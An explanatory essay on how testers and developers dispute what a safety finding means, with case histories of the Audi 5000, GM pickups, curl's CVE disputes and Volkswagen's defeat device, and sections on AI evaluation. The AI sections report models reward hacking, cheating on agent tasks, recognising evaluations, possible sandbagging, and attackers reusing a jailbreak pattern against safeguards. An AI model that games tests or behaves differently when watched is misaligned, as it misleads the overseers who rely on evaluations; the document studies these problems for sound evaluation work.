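# Disputes between independent testers and developers over what a safety finding means

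## From a test result to a claim about risk

Disputes over safety findings begin when an outside tester reports that a company's product failed a safety test, and the company replies that the failure does not show real danger. Carmakers have argued about this for decades with the organisations that crash-test their cars and measure their exhaust, and software companies have argued about it with the people who find security flaws in their code. AI companies now have the same dispute with the outside groups that test their models. Often both sides accept the test result but disagree about what can be concluded from it.

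The developer is the company that makes the product, such as a car, a program or an AI model. An independent tester is a person or body that tests a product it did not make. An adverse finding is a test result that counts against the product's safety. A tester's degree of independence depends on who pays it, who grants access to the product and who controls publication.

Safety engineers also distinguish between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" in its entry *hazard* (2013), and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm in its entry *risk* (2013). The British product-safety regulator defines risk in nearly the same way in OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*. A failed test is evidence of a hazard, but anyone who calls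 the product dangerous is making a claim about risk and needs to know how likely and how severe the harm is.

### Who does the testing

Some testers are government bodies. The US road-safety regulator crash-tests new cars, and the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, tests AI models. A regulator may also have the legal power to order a recall, which no private tester has.

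Insurers and consumers pay for a second kind of testing. Car insurers, which benefit from fewer and milder crashes, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. Consumer Reports, a membership organisation, buys the products it tests from shops. Neither needs a carmaker's permission, because anyone can buy a car. But when an AI model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer decides who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

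A contracted evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, and usually gets deeper access in return for accepting conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument about how dangerous its own models are. Their terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Conditions can also involve money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself said pooled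 or government funding would be better.

Unsolicited researchers are academics, security specialists and curious users who test without asking anyone and decide for themselves what to publish. They carry the most personal risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe AI models may lose their access or face legal threats.

Finally, the tester may be a rival or an investor. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models, an exchange that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts among the field's positive developments. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, can make money from an adverse finding, so they have reason to look hard for flaws and also to exaggerate them.

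All five kinds are outsiders in that they did not build the product, but other writers define outsiders differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation, on which METR's review of Anthropic would be second-party. Most of the AI testing that the public hears about is in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests, and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal.

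### Five steps from "it failed" to "it is dangerous"

Between the adverse finding and the claim of danger lie five steps, and the claim needs all of them:

1. The result is accurate.
2. The conditions that produced the failure occur in real use.
3. Safeguards do not stop the failure.
4. Harm follows from it.
5. The harm is large enough to act on.

Developers' objections sound alike in press statements, but they concern different steps, and it takes different evidence to answer them.

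"The test was faulty" is an objection about accuracy. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists ways an AI test can go wrong: the task may be impossible to solve, or the model may have seen the answers in training, refuse to take part, or gain credit through a shortcut in the scoring, known as reward hacking. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. In a test for dangerous abilities, a high score is the adverse finding, so a correction of that kind would remove half the cause for alarm. Combining many tests does not solve the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and warns that combined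 scores are hard to trust, partly because the benchmarks duplicate one another.

A test result can also be accurate without supporting the claim someone bases on it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help a user fix a failed experiment, though the two abilities may overlap.

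The objection "Nobody uses it like that" concerns the second step. Testers pick hard cases on purpose, since easy ones would reveal little. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual test inputs as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". The resulting percentage is a share of test runs. For example, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of those runs. How often it cheats for paying customers depends on exposure, meaning how often their work puts it in situations like Gray Swan's.

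Developers also often reply that the tester switched off the safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and blocks around a product. Testers often remove them to see what the underlying model can do. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the tester claims. OpenAI separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards hold. A test with the safeguards off can support a claim about what the model can do, and the developer's complaint doesn't weaken that claim. But the test doesn't measure the product as customers receive it, and a tester who presents it that way hasn't shown that the result holds with the safeguards on.

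Another argument is that a model alone is not enough to hurt someone. Meta's safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, describes the route to a catastrophe as "often extremely complex, involving numerous external elements beyond the frontier AI model". That is surely true of a biological weapon, which somebody must still make and release. The argument would be more convincing if developers described the route in detail. The same assessment gave Meta 39% for its risk-modelling methodology and suggested that the company identify each step of each pathway more precisely, for example with event trees, which are diagrams that trace everything that must happen after an initial failure.

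The last objection is that every product carries some risk and this one's is small enough to accept. Measurement alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much harm each failure does. Eight hundred failures may be negligible if each one garbles a line of text, but intolerable if each one is an airbag that does not open. Somebody has to set a threshold, the value at which a result counts as a failure or a danger.

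### A worked example

Take an invented product. A tester puts it in one awkward situation, with its safeguards off, and it fails in 80% of runs. In real use the situation arises once in 10,000 uses, and the safeguards stop 90% of the failures. The number of failures that get through is

uses × exposure × failure rate × share that the safeguards miss

which for a million uses comes to 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8. In 100 million uses it comes to 800.

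So the tester can report that the product fails eight times in ten while the developer reports that it fails once in 125,000 uses, and both can be correct, because the tester divides by test runs in the awkward situation and the developer divides by all uses. Each side also tends to publish the number it has, since the tester ran the test and the developer holds the usage records. Williams and colleagues say that the strongest evidence on how an AI model will behave in use comes from private data that only developers have.

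A failure rate of one in 125,000 queries isn't necessarily low, either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed language models answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, the developer's figure would mean 8,000 failures daily.

So far we have assumed that users encounter the awkward situation by chance, but attackers look for it. Suppose they are persistent enough that it arises once in 100 uses.

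| Out of 100 million uses | By chance | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Situation arises | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Product fails, before safeguards | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| Failure gets past safeguards | 800 | 80,000 |

The product and the test result are the same, but exposure has increased 100-fold, and the harm that the developer could call negligible has grown with it.

Even 80,000 is probably too low, because attackers also try to get around the safeguards. If the safeguards stop only half of the failures, 400,000 get through. Attackers can repeat their attempts as well. One attempt in the right situation succeeds 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1), but ten independent attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accepts that a low success rate can matter in practice if an attacker can keep trying. It describes a test of GPT-5.5 in which specialists at the UK AI Security Institute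 found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a tool to reuse it. Against an attacker with such a tool, the 90% block rate in the example would mean very little. OpenAI also cautions that a tester with an unrealistically large budget may overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

The multiplication is accurate only if the 80% is the failure rate in the situation as it really occurs, not in an exaggerated version of it, and the 90% comes from failures of the same kind. The result is also a number of failures, not injuries. If one in 100 uncaught failures hurts somebody, 800 failures mean 8 people hurt. With attackers, the same ratio gives 800 people hurt, and the ratio would presumably be worse because many attackers intend the harm.

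### Why a passed test settles no more

The same objections apply when a test finds no problem, but the two sides switch roles. The developer now wants to conclude from the test that the model is safe in real use, and the tester points out the missing steps in that argument. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

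The first worry is again accuracy, because a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it. AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to, an ability called evaluation awareness. The evaluation company Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and knows it is being tested could appear harmless and then behave differently in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. These figures show that the tests are easy to spot, but not that the model acted differently as a result, which is harder to establish. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure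 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and complains that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

Sample size is the other weakness. Suppose a product completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. By the usual statistical standard, 1,000 clean runs therefore cannot rule out a failure in about every 330 uses, even if the runs resemble real use perfectly. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 300,000 failures. Test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. Even much larger samples can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic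 failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, an example from Williams and colleagues, a sample of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it.

### Three views of the dispute

Developers tend to hold that a failed test shows at most a hazard, and that anyone who calls the product dangerous must supply evidence for the remaining steps. Many testers answer that developers use those steps to explain away real hazards. The developer keeps the usage data, and attackers can raise exposure overnight. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said in a keynote, reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". On a third view, the two sides often disagree about what counts as a failure and where to set the threshold, rather than about a fact. *AI's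 Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) draws on a sociological tradition that treats every metric as partial and contestable.

These views differ partly over evidence. One question is whether test results predict harm outside the test, which is called predictive validity. Another is whether the failure was caused by the product or by the test conditions, which are the settings, inputs, safeguards and surroundings that the tester chose. Other questions concern the people involved, such as whether the result depends on who pays the tester, who decides when a finding is published, and how much AI companies let outside evaluators see and say. Even if a tester and a developer agreed on all of these questions, they could still disagree about whether 800 failures in 100 million uses are too many.

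## The developers' case: failing a test is not the same as being dangerous

Developers who dispute an adverse finding argue that testers can create conditions no user encounters, and that testers gain attention or money from alarming results. They also say that false alarms cost money and pull engineers away from real faults, and that the people who built a product can best judge which faults matter.

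Daniel Stenberg makes this case bluntly. He leads the development of curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), one of a series of posts about the security reports his project receives, he complains that AI tools string curl's options together in "crazy combos" that nobody is likely to use, and that people then report the odd behaviour as a vulnerability. He estimates that there are about thirty billion copies of curl, so each vulnerability the project publishes creates work for security teams worldwide. If one copy in 1,000 takes somebody a minute to deal with, a single published vulnerability takes up 500,000 hours. Stenberg concludes that a responsible developer should sometimes decline to raise the alarm.

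AI companies make the point about test conditions more politely. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) says that outside tests with lowered safeguards do not measure "how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

### The Audi 5000

CBS's "60 Minutes" broadcast a story about the Audi 5000 on 23 November 1986, according to the archive of the journalists' association IRE. Drivers said the car had shot forward at full power while they were pressing the brake. The programme also showed an Audi moving off by itself. According to *In Defense of* (2007), a partisan account on the enthusiasts' site The Truth About Cars, an expert had fitted a device that shifted the car into drive. Any automatic car will then roll forward unless someone is pressing the brake.

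Time reported that people blamed sudden acceleration in the Audi for more than 1,300 accidents and five deaths. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1984 to about 12,000 a year by the early 1990s, according to Jalopnik's *You Can Blame 60 Minutes For 'Unintended Acceleration'*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered an independent review. In *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) studied ten cars from several makers, including two Audi 5000s, with help from a panel of outside experts. They reasoned that a car can't accelerate at full power unless something opens the throttle, that a broken mechanical part should leave evidence, and that investigators should be able to reproduce an electronic fault on a test bench. They found faults that could hold a throttle open, but these were easy to recognise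 after an accident. Brake failure must also leave physical traces, and they found these in only a handful of the thousands of cars in NHTSA's files. For the vast majority of incidents with no evident malfunction, they judged that the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator by mistake.

This supports the developers' case about as well as any history could. The television demonstration reproduced something no driver had complained of, and a careful investigation found no sign that the car was overpowering its brakes. But The Truth About Cars goes too far in writing that the regulator "fully exonerated" Audi. Pollard and Sussman found that the system controlling the engine's idle speed could fail in some Audi 5000s. The car would then accelerate at up to 0.3 g for less than two seconds, far short of full power but enough to startle a driver into hitting the wrong pedal. The pedals were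 also part of the problem. All the cars with the highest complaint rates had pedals that drivers could easily confuse, for instance because they sat close together or felt alike, although some cars with similar pedals drew few complaints.

The finding of "driver error" was therefore partly about the cars' design. Cars fitted with a shift-lock, which makes the driver press the brake before putting the car in gear, drew fewer complaints than comparable cars without one. Investigators also reached the pedal explanation by ruling out other causes, so it could still be wrong if there was a cause nobody thought to test. Belt (2025) argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* that the pedal explanation is wrong.

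### General Motors and "Dateline NBC"

Between 1973 and 1987 General Motors built full-size pickup trucks with fuel tanks on the sides, outside the frame. Critics said the tanks made the trucks likely to burn when hit from the side. On 17 November 1992 the programme "Dateline NBC" ran a 15-minute report on the trucks. According to *Communications and Media Law*, a media lawyer's account, most of the report dealt with the more than 100 lawsuits against GM. It also included 55 seconds of crashes that NBC had paid a consultant to stage on a rural road in Indiana, ending with a truck in flames.

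NBC did not tell viewers how the testers had prepared the trucks. According to Reason (1993), they had strapped remote-controlled model-rocket engines to one truck's frame to guarantee a fire. They had also overfilled its tank and used a nonstandard fuel cap, which popped off on impact. The rocket engines alone might have been defensible if disclosed, because testing whether leaking fuel could burn requires a spark. But the overfilled tank and nonstandard cap also cast doubt on whether the fuel would have leaked without them.

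A reader told Pete Pesterre, the editor of *Popular Hot Rodding*, that the tests were rigged. Pesterre tracked down firefighters who had been there, and he helped GM work out what had happened. On 8 February 1993 GM sued for defamation, and its general counsel, Harry Pearce, went through the evidence at a press conference of about two hours, recorded in General Motors (1993). NBC defended the programme that day and apologised on air the next, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. It also agreed to pay for GM's investigation. NBC's spokeswoman stressed that only one minute of the fifteen had been in dispute, but Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) found that the public trusted NBC News less afterwards.

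GM also attacked the testers' motives, alleging that plaintiffs' lawyers had helped orchestrate a campaign against its trucks. Audi's defenders had made a similar complaint. *Manufacturing the Audi Scare*, a 1989 opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal, accused the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, of selling its research to plaintiffs' lawyers. A financial interest is a good reason to check a result, but it was the evidence about the tank, the cap and the rockets that discredited NBC's demonstration.

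### What the regulator found about the trucks

GM had shown that the demonstration was worthless as evidence, but not that the trucks were safe. The regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation into their safety on 8 December 1992, two months before NBC's apology, after two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, petitioned for one. Marray reported at the time that GM welcomed the investigation as a move away from "sensationalised" claims.

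The regulator used accident records and its own crash tests. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) reports that, in side-impact crashes involving a fire from 1979 to 1993, 2.8 times as many people died per registered truck per year in GM pickups as in Ford pickups. That count includes people killed by the impact. When investigators counted only crashes in which fire was recorded as the most harmful event, the ratio rose to 3.4.

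GM replied that its trucks attracted different drivers, who drove differently. NHTSA rejected this because the rate of deaths from fire had fallen steeply after GM moved the tanks inside the frame for the 1988 model year. In laboratory tests, GM's tanks leaked in some side impacts in which Ford's did not. GM could have called those impacts extreme, since they were well above the speed in the federal fuel-safety standard, but readings from the crash dummies indicated that people could have survived them if there had been no fire.

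NHTSA also found no evidence that the trucks had failed to meet the federal standard when new. GM was therefore relying on a passed test, but the test crashes were much milder than the ones that killed people. GM's greater knowledge of its product did not settle the matter in its favour either, because NHTSA concluded that the company had known in the early 1970s that side-mounted tanks carried a higher risk of fire than feasible alternatives.

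The risk to any one owner was small. NHTSA expected about five extra deaths from fire in 1994. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the government estimated 4.5 million of the trucks were still on the road, while GM estimated 6.7 million. By either count, that is roughly one extra death a year per million trucks. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña nevertheless made an initial decision in October 1994 that the trucks had a safety defect. The Roanoke Times reported that he blamed the tanks for 150 deaths. GM answered that the trucks outperformed many newer vehicles.

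The two sides settled on 2 December 1994 without a recall, and GM agreed to provide $51 million for safety programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Model for Government-Big 3 Relations* (1994). The formal agreement, printed in NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995), committed GM to support a tougher fuel-safety standard with higher-speed crash tests. The department vacated Peña's initial decision "for procedural reasons" and never made a final one. Peña said that a recall would have taken years in court while the trucks stayed on the road, but insiders in WardsAuto's *Pena throws in towel on GM truck recall* said the Justice Department had told him he could not win.

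The fake fire didn't show whether the trucks were dangerous, and neither does a settlement reached that way. The accident data are much better evidence, and they point to a real hazard.

### curl and the false alarms

Most software flaws hurt nobody before someone reports them, so there are rarely accident records to consult, and people argue over severity instead. A publicly known flaw usually gets a number in CVE, a shared list that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then gives it a severity score out of 10.

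In August 2023 Stenberg learned that someone had obtained a CVE number for an old curl bug and that NVD had scored it 9.8, or "critical". He responded with *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023). The bug was in an option that sets how many seconds curl waits before it retries a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If a user asked for 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, the result was too big for 64-bit arithmetic and wrapped around to 384 milliseconds, so curl retried too early. A researcher had reported this in 2019, and the curl project had fixed it within two months as an ordinary bug.

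NVD told Stenberg that it assumes the worst when information is missing, so as not to understate a danger. It then offered to cut the score to 3.3, as he recounts in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023). MITRE refused to withdraw the record, arguing that repeated retries could overload a server. Stenberg replied that the bug had never affected anyone who wasn't deliberately trying to trigger it.

Stenberg seems to have been right on the facts, and a score of 9.8 assigned because information was missing is a poor guide to what needs fixing. There is still a case for letting outsiders file reports. One reader replied to Stenberg's first post that if only a project's maintainers could file them, some vendors would hide their flaws.

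The curl project can now assign its own CVE numbers, subject to appeal. The first appeal came in February 2026, over a bug that could make curl accept the wrong website's security certificate if the web address began with a dot. Such addresses are not valid in the internet's naming system. The project had fixed the bug but refused to call it a vulnerability. MITRE ruled in curl's favour, and Stenberg reprints the ruling in *a CVE dispute* (2026).

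By then Stenberg's bigger problem was vulnerability reports that AI tools had made up. Curl had paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019, and during 2025 people sent in more and more of these false reports, each of which volunteers had to disprove. Stenberg stopped the rewards on 31 January 2026, calling the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project tried taking reports on another platform, decided that this was a mistake, and went back to the old one in March, still without rewards, as he explains in *curl security moves again* (2026).

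The junk reports then almost disappeared. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, which matched or beat the rate before the AI flood. Better AI tools, rather than the end of the rewards, were probably responsible for much of the improvement, since people from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

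The reports got better, but they also arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. The maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July and spent part of the month on delayed improvements. This is good evidence that security reports divert repair work. It is weaker evidence against testers, since by 2026 most of the reports described a real problem, even if it was only an ordinary bug.

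In November, at the project's request, Anthropic's code-scanning service sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which probably reduced the share confirmed.

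Seven weeks earlier, though, an Anthropic researcher using the same service had reported one of the worst curl flaws in years. In rare circumstances, it let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely, but the project still brought its next release forward by two weeks. A scanner's reports can be worth reading even if eight or nine out of ten are false alarms.

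### What OpenAI asks of an outside evaluation

If developers object to bad tests, they should be able to describe a good one. OpenAI did so in its playbook of May 2026, which asks evaluators to begin by stating the claim they want to support, because different claims need different tests:

- To show what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use.
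- To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question.

The setup includes the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. Evaluators also choose a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says that such a score should be treated as a result for the budget used, not as the model's limit. This is a striking position for a developer, since it means that a weak test can make a model look safer than it is.

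Evaluators should also report how they looked for errors, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's example is a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. OpenAI wants readers to see both the high scores and the signs of suspicion.

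A sceptical tester could accept nearly all of this. If NBC had followed a rule to disclose exactly what it tested, viewers would have known about the rockets, the cap and the overfilled tank. Some evaluators already work much like this. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the harness and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR warned readers that its measurement depended heavily on its own validity checks.

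The tester would probably be warier of the request to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. A Codex baseline is a sensible minimum because customers use Codex, but a tester who relies only on the developer's tools and advice may share the developer's blind spots. The word "credible" could also cause disputes. OpenAI is right to warn about unrealistically large budgets, but a developer could make that objection to any successful attack. The two sides would do better to agree on the attacker's skill and budget before the test.

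OpenAI's playbook also has gaps. It doesn't cover how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions, although test conditions are central to those disputes too, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the UK AI Security Institute show. Most of the duties in the playbook fall on the evaluator. OpenAI promises to share setup advice and, where needed, records of a model's reasoning, but it does not ask developers to publish how often the tested situation arises in real use. A sceptical tester would want that figure and the freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

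## The testers' case: developers explain away real hazards

Testers who distrust developers' objections point out that developers have the advantage in these disputes. A developer knows how its product works and has records of how customers use it, while an outside tester usually sees only what the product did in a test. The developer can produce a technical explanation for a bad result in an afternoon, and the tester may need months to check it. If it proves wrong, the developer can offer another. The product stays on sale in the meantime, so the company benefits from each delay whether or not its explanations are true.

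On this view, replies such as "nobody uses it like that" deserve little weight until the developer provides evidence that others can check. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the strongest example, because the company later admitted in court that it had misled regulators who questioned it about emissions.

### The laboratory and the road

To sell a new car model in the United States, a maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires showing that the car passes a laboratory emissions test. The car's wheels turn on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American schedule, FTP-75, covers 17.8 km in about 31 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators can compare cars fairly because the schedule is fixed, but engineers also know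 exactly what the car will have to do at each second of the test.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and breathing problems. European Commission researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times as much NOx as European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, suspected that Europe's tests were weaker than America's, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It decided to measure emissions from European diesels sold in the United States, apparently without expecting to find any cheating there.

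The ICCT gave the work to West Virginia University. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled in a conference talk that the university's team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

### Three cars in California

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars, labelled A, B and C. Scientific American later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system. A probe at the tailpipe drew exhaust through a heated tube to an analyser inside the car, a meter measured the exhaust flow, and a GPS receiver tracked the distance. Multiplying the NOx concentration by the exhaust flow gives the mass of NOx, and dividing that by the distance gives grams per kilometre.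 A separate petrol generator, rather than the car's engine, powered the equipment.

The team drove all three cars on five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, downtown Los Angeles, a road in the foothills, and the centres of San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, almost 4,000 km. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, ran the two Volkswagens through the standard test cycle in its own laboratory. The US limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

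| Car | NOx on the five road routes, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx on the laboratory cycle, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | about 0.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | about 0.4 |
| BMW X5 | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain route | not part of CARB's tests |

Per kilometre, then, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory.

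Several innocent explanations already looked unlikely. The cars had no fault codes, and the team had compared the portable equipment with CARB's laboratory instruments. The road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises NOx emissions. The Jetta emitted 19% to 90% more NOx while its soot filter was cleaning itself, far too small an increase to explain a 15-fold excess. Volkswagen couldn't easily blame unusual roads either, because the Jetta was at least 15 times over the limit on a downtown Los Angeles route that closely followed the one engineers had used to develop the laboratory cycle.

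Even so, the results did not prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving, but it exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road, so a car with no sign of cheating could still fail badly under hard conditions. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the Seattle trip but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues accused no one and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

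### Eighteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* describes what they did next, in a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true. Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators. By 28 April it had briefed a supervisor on the fines the company might face if anyone discovered the real cause. Supervisors decided to hide that cause while appearing to cooperate. Good Morning America reported that Oliver Schmidt, a manager who dealt with US emissions rules, allegedly wrote to colleagues that "it should first be decided whether we are honest" and that, if not, everything would stay as it was.

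CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen's representatives blamed driving patterns and technical problems for the difference between laboratory and road emissions. These explanations were useful as excuses because they were plausible. Driving patterns do affect emissions, so CARB could not dismiss the explanations without more testing.

In December 2014 Volkswagen began a recall to update the cars' software, which was supposed to fix the problem. CARB then retested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, the recall had only a limited benefit, and none of the technical problems Volkswagen had suggested could explain the readings.

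The regulators threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which would have kept the cars off the American market. The university had no such power. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015, but an employee ignored it and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. On 3 September Volkswagen formally admitted to using a defeat device, the legal term for a feature that switches off or weakens emissions controls outside the test. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

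Volkswagen gave similar explanations about its larger 3.0-litre engines. In March 2015 staff of its subsidiary Audi told CARB that these engines did not have the problem, and CARB approved the new models the next day. When the EPA accused the company in November of cheating with these engines too, Volkswagen replied that it had installed no software to change emissions "in a forbidden manner". Seventeen days later Audi's representatives conceded that one undisclosed feature was a defeat device, and in July 2016 they conceded that parts of two undisclosed features were defeat devices.

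Outsiders could not have settled the matter by asking for documents either, because about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of files as the admission approached. The company later recovered many of them.

### How the software recognised a test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel for new American emissions limits. Their supervisors realised that they could not make one that met the limits and would also sell well, so engineers borrowed an idea from Audi and gave the car two modes. The software compared how the car was being driven with the published test schedules. If they matched, the car ran in "dyno mode" with its emissions controls fully working. Otherwise it ran in a mode that emitted far more NOx. When some engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor told them, in substance, not to get caught.

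The EPA's notice, as quoted by Scientific American, lists steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals that the software used to recognise a test. In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car would start in road mode and switch to dyno mode only when it recognised a test. They also added the steering-wheel check, because a car on test rollers is not steered. Volkswagen put the change into new cars from 2013 and into older ones through later updates. It told customers and regulators that an update in about 2014 would improve the cars, but the update also made the cheating more precise.

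The steering check is much harder to excuse than a high reading on a hill. An engineer might have a reason to weaken the emissions controls for a while in cold air or under a heavy load, but not to strengthen them because the steering wheel is straight. The check also suggests a better experiment than another road trip, which is to repeat the laboratory cycle and change only a signal that should make no difference, such as the steering angle. If NOx then jumps, the cause can't be hills, traffic or temperature. The EPA began screening for defeat devices a week after its notice, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

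The university's tests made it implausible that faulty cars or cold engines explained the excess emissions, and CARB's retests ruled out the technical problems that Volkswagen proposed. The proof that Volkswagen had acted deliberately came from inside the company. One engineer had written in 2006 that the Audi software, as it stood, was "pure" cycle-beating. Without the employee who abandoned the company's script, CARB would still have had an unexplained excess, and Volkswagen could have kept proposing causes for as long as it was willing to go without new certificates.

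Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither the carmakers' own tests of cars in use nor the EPA's surveillance had revealed a problem. Seven makers of truck engines had already paid more than a billion dollars in 1998 to settle similar charges. Drew Kodjak, the ICCT's executive director, told Scientific American that without random testing "you might not get caught".

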